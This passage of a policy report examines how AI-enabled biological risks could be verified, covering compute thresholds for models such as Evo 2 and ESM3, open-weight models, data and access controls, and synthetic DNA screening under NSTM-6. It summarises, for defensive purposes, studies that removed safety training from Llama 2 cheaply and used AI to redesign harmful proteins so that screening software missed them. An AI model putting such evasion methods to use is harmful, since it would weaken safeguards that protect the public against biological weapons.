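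President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for an outside auditor, but no court can enforce it. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to accept embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company could see unreleased models and notice changes between formal tests, which a visiting inspector might miss. They would also depend on the company for access.

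Voluntary commitments can change quickly. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy at any time, and that the February 2026 version broke promises people had relied on. In June 2026, Anthropic itself called for binding government rules that would make frontier developers test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026).

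All the American measures are domestic, so they give China no right to check OpenAI and the United States no access to DeepSeek.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Most of these checks depend on people using a model through its developer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on private computers without the filters. The developer then has no customers to vet or usage to log, and it can't withdraw copies that people have already made. Theft of a private model has the same effect, except that fewer people have the copy and the developer may not know about it. Of the twelve companies in the looser count, only Anthropic has never published the weights of a language model, although several of the others keep their strongest models private.

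Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are published. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed most of it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging the model's general abilities. An inspector therefore has to test an open-weight model in the most dangerous form a user could give it. OpenAI tried this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training them to be as capable as possible in biology and then testing them.

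Removing hazardous material from the training data may be a more lasting safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, although they could still use hazardous information that a user supplied with a question. The models were small, so a large developer would have to show that the method works at frontier scale. The method is attractive for verification because someone could check the training data before a model is released.

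Publishing a model's weights makes one part of verification easier. Any government can download the model, test it and retrain it without asking the developer, who no longer has secret weights to protect. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, inspecting the published file exposes almost nothing unrelated to the rule being checked. But the test may come too late, because a government that finds a dangerous ability in a published model can't recall the model.

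The EU Act applies its main safety duties to open-weight models if they pose a systemic risk. But in the United States, the news site Forkast reports that the AI framework the White House completed in August 2026 excludes them from federal security review. A review before publication is an inspector's last chance to prevent the release of an open-weight model. After that, a verifier has to rely on checks at later steps, such as the purchase of synthetic DNA.

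## Specialised biological models that need little computing power

Biologists often redesign proteins with software that none of the dozen frontier developers made. Specialised biological models are trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and most of the publicly documented ones come from universities. A rule on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would cover none of the specialised models whose training compute is known.

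ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, covers a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, explain that a user supplies whatever is known about a protein and the model predicts the rest. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, predicts and generates DNA, and can process up to a million letters of it at a time. A chatbot can explain a subject to someone who asks a vague question, but neither of these models holds a conversation, and a user of ESM3 has to know which protein to start from, judge whether the answer makes sense and then test it in a laboratory.

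These models are also small. Most in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier run. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than computing power does. Villalobos and Atanasov found in an earlier survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, that biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

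### The training compute of Evo 2 and ESM3

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each letter, which gives a total of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The chip-count formula used for clusters converts this to about 700 H100s running for 90 days. The chips would draw 1 megawatt and cost about $21 million.

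The project actually used more chips, 2,048 H100s according to Nvidia. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says training took several months. At 40% utilisation, 2,048 chips would have finished in about one month, so they probably ran less efficiently than the formula assumes or did other work as well. They would still have drawn only about 3 megawatts.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters. With the 771 billion units of data they cite, however, the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The published figure is plausible for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, if training passed over the data two or three times. The smallest version therefore probably took about a hundredth of the computation usually quoted for ESM3. This matters because it is also the hardest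 version to control, since anyone can download it, while the larger ones run behind the company's own interface with safety filters.

| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest version (estimate) | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 3 kW |
| US order of 2023, biological-sequence data | 10²³ | 32 | 45 kW |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 340 | 0.5 MW |
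| Evo 2, largest version (estimate) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 700 | 1 MW |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| US order of 2023, all models | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |

Colossus 2, the largest site in the earlier table of data centres, could train Evo 2 in about an hour. Many universities have computing centres that could do it in a few months, and a search for buildings with unusual power demand would not identify these centres.

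### A lower threshold for biological data

The American executive order of 2023 tried to deal with this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report any such model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the reports had to cover cybersecurity, tests for dangerous behaviour and other risk management. Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 exceed the threshold, but the smallest ESM3 probably does not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

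A low threshold can work reasonably well as a domestic reporting requirement, because universities and companies publish their models and have little reason to hide them. It is harder to verify when a party lies, because a run of 10²³ operations needs only 32 chips, which fit in four ordinary servers. Random checks of about 1,400 registered chips would probably reveal that 32,000 were missing. For the same chance of detecting that 700 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 64,000 chips, and about 1.3 million to detect that 32 were missing.

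*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that biological tools generally need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also apply to many more developers. The paper questioned whether computation is a good measure of risk in biology, since researchers have not established how much these tools improve with more computation. If data matters more, a small model trained on unusual data could be more dangerous than a large one trained without it.

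Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original computation, so a rule that counts only new operations would not cover it. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey (253 of 1,196) were fine-tuned from existing models, including 58 from ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3.

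Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, although they think it should. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk, and the criteria mention biological sequences, but the model must first count as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the law more broadly. A broader reading would let the Commission demand documents from a known developer in the EU market, but it would not help anyone find an undeclared model.

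### How many tools there are

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives 1,107 for what appears to be the same analysis. Epoch AI's survey used similar categories but covered models released since September 2024, including frontier language models.

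| | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | About 1,100 tools, from 76 countries | 1,196 models |
| Examined most closely | 57 leading tools | 72 notable models |
| Openness | 82.5% of the 57 had at least one open-source component | 23% published their weights and 58% the code to run the model |
| Judgement of risk | Scored each of the 57 on abilities open to misuse, maturity and availability | Gave no risk score. Recorded that 2.5% had a documented risk assessment |

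RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning they needed a closer look. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers need the same predictions, so an inspector who found such a tool in a laboratory would learn little about the laboratory's purpose.

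Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open-source. Availability counted towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated red. But Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy it was to obtain. Developers apparently did not restrict access to the riskier tools any more than to the rest.

Epoch AI found safeguards in only 3.2% of all the models it surveyed, and in 1.4% when it left out frontier language models. It used AI software to read most of the papers, then checked by hand every model that the software had recorded as having safeguards. This check would remove false reports but would not find safeguards that the software had missed, so the true share may be somewhat higher. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey with a similar result, 3% of 375 tools. These percentages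 do not measure whether the safeguards work.

Forty inspection visits a year, each dealing with one biological model, would cover about 3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Epoch AI says it knows little about the models that drug companies develop for their own use, and inspecting those would expose valuable research that has nothing to do with weapons. RAND is building an observatory that will search the web for new tools and give governments more detailed assessments than it gives the public. It should help regulators keep up with published tools, but not with those of a weapons programme, which has no reason to publish them.

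### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Small models can already help design a working virus. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in laboratory tests. King and colleagues describe this as the first time genome language models had generated complete bacteriophage genomes.

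The designs started from ΦX174, a small bacteriophage that biologists have studied for decades. Bacteriophages do not infect people (Science News, *AI generated its first working genome*). Chan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that Evo 2 produces viable bacteriophages only within a narrow range of known relatives. They also found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and showing in the laboratory that it worked. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) judged that designing a new virus capable of causing an epidemic would be difficult at every stage, from design to testing.

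The bacteriophage study is therefore weak evidence that Evo 2 could help to make a weapon. It is much better evidence that capable biological models can fall below computing thresholds, because training Evo 2 took only about 2% of the 10²⁶ operations specified in the general American rule. If a later model of similar size could design something dangerous, cluster inspections aimed at frontier training would not detect it.

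### Controlling data and access instead

Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral sequences, and both models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Chan and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, after which the model showed a modest ability at a task the exclusion was meant to prevent. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on language models were more encouraging, because the filtered models resisted a good deal of further training.

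Excluding viruses from training data may also remove less ability than developers intend. Living things share ancestors, so a model may learn something about an excluded virus from its relatives. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats this as an open question. If much of the ability carries over, withholding a few groups of viruses will achieve little.

A verifier could check a rule that excludes certain sequences from training data by searching the data for them and then testing the finished model. A cryptographic commitment made during training could link the data to the model. For the 46% of models in Epoch AI's survey whose developers share their training data, outsiders could do much of the search without visiting the developer. But these checks would cover only the model as released. A user who downloads the weights can later train the model on the excluded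 data, privately and on a few chips.

That makes access to the data important. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on the most sensitive biological data, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such controls might work. The controls would focus on new data that links changes in a virus's genes to changes in its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads, while most biological data would stay open. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the idea to the handling of sensitive health records.

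Data of this kind may be the nearest thing to a chokepoint for specialised models, because producing it takes skilled staff and often experiments on dangerous pathogens. Funders and journals could require scientists to deposit it in controlled databases, and a regulator could audit who had used them. An international verifier would have a harder job, because copying a file removes nothing from the original database and nobody can recall data that is already public. A government could also produce its own data in its own laboratories, where inspectors would face the Convention's long-standing problem of verifying laboratory work. The existing evidence shows that missing data weakens a model, but not that controls would keep the data from a determined state.

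Another option is to control who uses the finished model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, criteria for legitimate users and procedures for verifying them. (Here "managed access" refers to people who use a model, not to inspectors at a site.) Google DeepMind already restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to chosen targets, to selected researchers. Such arrangements are unusual; only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey were available solely through a developer-controlled interface.

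The organisation that hosts a model can keep records of its users, and an inspector could examine those records much like a frontier developer's logs. Checks on users could stop an impostor or someone with no credible reason for access. They are weaker against a government, which can apply through a respectable institute that also does military work. There is little evidence yet on how many harmful users these checks would turn away.

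Restricting one model may not help for long if another team can reproduce it. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, had an open-source competitor called Boltz-1 within six months. NTI reports that Boltz-1 had comparable abilities but took only a quarter of the computation to train. Developers would need to agree on which tools to restrict before any of them published an equivalent.

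### Whether general-purpose models matter more

Some analysts think that rules should concentrate on chatbots and other general-purpose models. A specialised model is of little use to someone who cannot interpret a protein sequence, whereas a general-purpose model can explain the science, plan the work and help when something goes wrong. Far more people lack biological training than have it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers the lowering of barriers for untrained people the most immediate risk of misuse, but it says that open-source biological tools contribute to this as well as language models.

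The evidence that language models help novices is stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Two earlier studies, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND, found no statistically significant benefit, but they used much older models. The randomised laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also found no clear improvement in beginners' success.

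John Halstead of the research organisation GovAI argues that specialised tools may be more dangerous than chatbots. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, he calls the idea that chatbots could help novices cause a pandemic controversial and says that biological tools will probably need a separate policy. A weapon-maker who wants something worse than a natural pathogen needs help with design, which these tools are designed to provide.

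Which argument matters more depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. It makes sense for a domestic law against terrorists to start with frontier developers, because their models may help beginners, but a government can hire biologists who already know how to use a specialised model. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but warn that even a small gain could matter more when a state has skilled staff and advanced laboratories. Verification that covered only frontier models would leave out tools that such a state might find useful.

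Researchers are also starting to use the two kinds of model together. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects biologists to put their questions to AI agents that run a range of specialised tools and explain the results. NTI notes that coding agents can already use biological tools to produce working analyses from a researcher's general instructions, and that some AI companies limit public access to this combination of agents and tools.

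If an agent runs on a frontier developer's servers, the company's logs can give an inspector evidence of which biological tools the agent used and for whom. A beginner may depend on such an agent, but a trained biologist can download Evo 2 and run it directly, leaving no record outside the laboratory's own computers.

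## Checking the suppliers of synthetic DNA

A virus designed with Evo 2 is only a text file until someone makes the DNA, and most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA instead of making their own. The supplier learns the requested sequence and the customer's identity before it ships anything, so a rule on suppliers can stop a dangerous order in time.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of DNA with more than 200 other points where governments might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs synthetic DNA, and a supplier can learn more about a buyer's intentions from a sequence than from an order for pipettes. But a weapon-maker can grow anthrax from a natural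 strain without ordering any DNA, and IFP considers collections of live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint. DNA suppliers matter most for agents that are designed, or rebuilt from a published sequence, which are also the ones where AI design tools could help.

### From order to delivery

Synthesis screening means checking an order for DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before filling the order. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how his company and other DNA suppliers do this. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and decide whether to make the DNA.

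The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The American framework of 2024 used a "best match" rule (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). For each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, the software found the closest known sequence. If that sequence belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, the stretch was a sequence of concern, unless an unregulated organism had an identical one.

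Each step leaves evidence that an outsider could examine.

| Step | What the supplier does | What an inspector could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Receives a sequence, a name and a delivery address | Order records, compared with payments and shipments | A dishonest supplier can leave an order out |
| Sequence check | Runs the sequence through screening software | The software version, its settings and its answers to test sequences | The database may be incomplete or out of date |
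| Customer check | Confirms identity, institution and purpose | The documents that staff relied on | Legitimacy is partly a judgement |
| Decision | Fills, delays or refuses the order | Who decided and why | Staff may overrule a correct warning |
| Record | Stores the sequence, the customer's details and the result | Whether the stored files are complete and unaltered | The supplier keeps them |
| Report | Tells the authorities about a suspicious order | Whether each unresolved warning led to a report | Another country's police may not share what they receive |

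Checking the sequence is cheap. IFP says that free tools can screen thousands of letters a second and that no supplier can credibly call this step too expensive. Checking the customer costs more, because someone has to look up publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. In a study that IFP cites, human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210.

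Inspectors can take a sample of past orders and run the sequences through software they trust, much as a verifier of computing clusters might re-run part of a training job. They can also place test orders without visiting the supplier. One order to each of 200 suppliers, at the prices above, would cost between $14,000 and $42,000, plus staff time. Unlike a visit, a test order shows what a supplier does when it doesn't know it is being watched. A foreign verifier would need legal permission to place such orders, and a supplier that recognised them could handle them more carefully than other orders.

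Sales that a supplier keeps off its books are harder to find. An inspector could compare the order records with the synthesis machines' usage logs and with purchases of the chemicals the machines use. The order records also contain secrets, most of them commercial, such as the sequence of a drug company's unannounced product. Inspectors could protect many of these secrets by having software screen the stored sequences on the supplier's premises and release only the results. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a commercial DNA supplier is less integrated with military work than a computing cluster that armed forces rent.

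### How many suppliers there are

Three figures for the size of the trade appear to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 | Companies that make gene-length DNA | Choosing whom to inspect under a rule on genes |
| More than 700 | Companies on a world map of the trade, including resellers and makers of synthesis machines | Deciding whom a law should cover |
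| About 80% | Share of world capacity that an industry group has long claimed for its members | Estimating how much ordinary trade gets screened |

The first figure comes from IFP, which places 33% of the 200 companies (roughly 66) in China, 25% (50) in the United States and 11% (22) in the European Union. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives China a similar share, about 34%. Long DNA is hard to make accurately, which limits the number of companies.

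The second figure comes from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of the companies on IBBIS's map have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the other 630 or more may screen orders without announcing it. However, researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

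Members of the industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), promise to follow a common screening procedure. The group estimates that its members hold 80% of synthesis capacity, but a few very large members could account for most of that. Share of capacity is also a poor measure of whether screening would stop a determined buyer, who needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, however small.

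A verifier needs to count the companies that can make what the rule covers. About 200 can make genes. IFP estimates that up to five times as many make short pieces of DNA, called oligonucleotides, so a rule that also covers these applies to many more companies. Resellers don't make DNA, but a verifier still needs their records when the manufacturer knows the reseller but not the final customer.

Under the earlier detection formula, the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how many companies the definition covers. Suppose one company is breaking the rule, inspectors make 40 visits, and a visit to that company reveals the breach with probability 0.8. The chance of detection is 16% among 200 companies, 4.6% among 700 and 3.2% among 1,000. In the same example, it is 0.1% for laboratories and 80% for computing clusters. Test orders bring the chance for DNA suppliers much closer to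 that for clusters, since a verifier can afford to send one to every company.

### From self-attestation to certification

Screening of synthetic DNA in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the first government guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The 2024 framework added a financial incentive by telling researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

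A supplier qualified by declaring that it complied. CDC, the American public health agency, provided a template for the declaration, and suppliers could choose their own screening software. Under the framework, suppliers were due to start checking stretches of 200 nucleotides in April 2025 and stretches of 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From October 2026 they would also have to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism the sequences came from.

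In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which left suppliers unsure what would follow. By 2 October 2026, eleven days before the second stage was due, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

The White House published the replacement policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, is responsible for much of the work.

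| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the supplier | The supplier's own statement | Certification as an "Adherent Supplier" |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned for October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Testing | None required | NIST tests both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks |
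| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screener also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, which would let investigators trace old sales as UNSCOM did in Iraq. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Until now suppliers have compiled their own lists, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned that a customer could try several companies, hoping one would miss the sequence.

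The change in reporting matters most for verification in the strict sense, because a supplier that ignores a warning can expect the screener to have sent the same warning to the authorities. Test orders and shipping records are still necessary, because the supplier and the screener could collude, or the supplier could withhold an order from the screener.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, also applies.

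Earlier federal guidance, summarised in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, only recommended that makers of benchtop synthesizers check sequences and verify customers. NSTM-6 requires authorisation before printing, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An inspector could test this by giving the machine a job it should refuse. The inspector would also have to establish that the owner has not altered the machine, much as a data centre inspector has to trust the chips.

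### What the American policy leaves out

Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy are subject to available funding and that a future administration can rewrite the policy.

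Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. He also objected that DNA shorter than 50 nucleotides goes unchecked. Shorter pieces are harder to screen because they contain less information and are more likely to resemble something harmless, but IFP says that software from SecureDNA, a Swiss organisation, can screen pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. No supplier can see what a customer has bought elsewhere, and work on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare orders is at an early stage.

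Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new benchtop synthesizers but not those already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require them to. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, although it encourages suppliers to apply it to every order. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening and may win orders from competitors that do.

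Two bills in Congress would partly close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The rules would be due within one year of enactment, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is apparently the one that ChinaTalk describes as narrower. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Both will expire with the current Congress if they do not pass by early January, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

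Unusually, many suppliers want to be regulated. Gammack calls the IGSC's arrangement "largely an honor system" and asks Congress for enforceable rules. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials were among those who signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the announcement). Support from suppliers makes a law easier to pass, but large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules could entrench the leading companies.

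### Rules in other countries

| Jurisdiction | What the rule provides for | Latest reported status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA must screen. Member states audit them, and fines reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Benchtop machines must have screening functions | The Commission proposed it in December 2025. Adoption expected in 2027 |
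| United Kingdom | Guidance on sequence and customer checks, including for benchtop machines | Voluntary since October 2024. The government has made mandatory screening a priority |
| New Zealand | Approval and oversight of suppliers, with offences for breaking the rules | A bill before parliament, stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

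Mehta and Hopkins report that the Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the IGSC and attest that they follow its procedure. The international standard ISO 20688-2 has also included screening requirements since 2024, but it is binding only if a government or customer insists on it.

American rules reach some foreign suppliers through their customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that U.S. buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business has to meet their requirements. IFP found a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. The rules have less influence on a Chinese supplier that sells mainly in China, and they give the United States no right to examine that supplier's sales that the rules don't cover.

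ChinaTalk argues that screening belongs in the talks between the United States and China because it is narrow, relatively easy to verify and cheap for both sides. The comparison with computing clusters supports the claim about verification. American and Chinese officials could agree on a list of sequences, send test orders to each other's suppliers and compare the results, with no new hardware. They would have to agree on the software, though. Nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, and a Chinese government might not want them to see Chinese customers' orders. IBBIS developed a free tool, the Common Mechanism, with experts from four continents, and Zakaria and colleagues explain that its Swiss base is meant to avoid any appearance of belonging to one national system. (One of them works for IBBIS and another for SecureDNA.)

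A shared screening rule would still reveal little about a government that makes its own DNA.

### Tests of whether screening works

In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. The IGSC formed a few years later, but more recent tests have also raised concerns. Sentinel Bio staff wrote for IFP that a company shipped a short fragment of the Ebola genome to their shared office in 2025 without asking any questions.

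Edison, Toner and Esvelt ran a red-team test, in which researchers pose as attackers to find weaknesses. They approached 38 suppliers on behalf of an invented organisation with no laboratory. According to Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of the 38 shipped DNA from the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members and 24 of the 25 other companies. Membership of the consortium therefore made no visible difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

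No law controlled the material that the suppliers shipped, so the test measured their caution rather than their compliance with a rule. It also tried only one kind of order, and a supplier that failed might have stopped other kinds. IFP, apparently referring to the same test, says its method was "hotly debated" but that three unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Two of these date from 2023 and 2024. The Sentinel Bio staff collaborated on the third and reviewed evidence from the other two. Withholding the results avoids advertising weaknesses, but outsiders must then take the conclusion largely on trust.

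The tests also found that some suppliers that claimed to screen under the 2024 framework did not screen well enough, according to IFP. A signed self-attestation was therefore poor evidence of adequate screening, even from a company that had volunteered it.

A second group of tests covers only the screening software. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them reliably. They designed more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins on computers and ran them through four screening tools. They did not physically make any of the harmful proteins. The software companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. After the fixes, the tools flagged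 on average about 97% of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to keep their original function.

That is a large improvement, but the test can't show how dangerous the remaining 3% were, because a redesigned protein may not work. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory experiments. It concludes that AI-assisted evasion is not the most urgent problem while a buyer can find a supplier that doesn't screen. That ranking is persuasive for now, but it would change if most suppliers screened and protein design tools became more dependable, and people are working towards both.

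Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests of the updated software, performance still varied between tools and short sequences remained difficult. A certificate can therefore go out of date, just as a safety test of an AI model can. An inspector needs to know which version of the software a supplier was running on the day of an order, and whether it was the latest. Some developers are trying to predict what a sequence does instead of identifying which known organism it resembles. Mehta and Hopkins expect standards based on function to last longer than fixed lists, and describe NIST's early results as encouraging.

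### How much coverage is enough

IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen orders and customers, and that 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated the targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the day after the White House published NSTM-6.

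The coverage target comes from a model that Sentinel Bio developed with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert. The model breaks an attempt to obtain a dangerous sequence into steps and assigns a probability to each. The person may give up or be arrested before ordering. If not, they may know of a supplier that doesn't screen, or they may happen to pick one that doesn't screen or that screens badly. If a supplier refuses the order, it may report them. Anyone who has failed but is still free and willing can try again.

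IFP finds that raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing and that screening becomes much more useful above 50–60%. A simplified version shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that a screening supplier catches the order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good, through arrest or discouragement. A buyer who chooses suppliers at random eventually succeeds with probability

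P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

The table uses e = 0.9 and r = 0.5. The values are invented, and the formula leaves out people who never place an order because they fear being caught.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer knows nothing about who screens | Buyer has an even chance of knowing a supplier that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% | 85% |
| 80% | 44% | 72% |
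| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the buyer's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% would lower that chance by 12. Early gains are small because a buyer who is occasionally refused can usually try elsewhere, whereas at high coverage each new attempt carries a serious risk of another refusal and a report to the police. The formula has no sudden threshold, and IFP also says that nothing special happens at exactly 80%.

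The result depends heavily on how often a refusal ends the attempt. If only one refusal in ten does, the buyer's chance at 80% coverage is 80% instead of 44%. Suppliers therefore have to keep records and report suspicious customers, and police have to act on the reports. Police would not act against a buyer working for their own government, so the model applies to terrorists and other private buyers and is of little use for judging whether a state is complying with a treaty.

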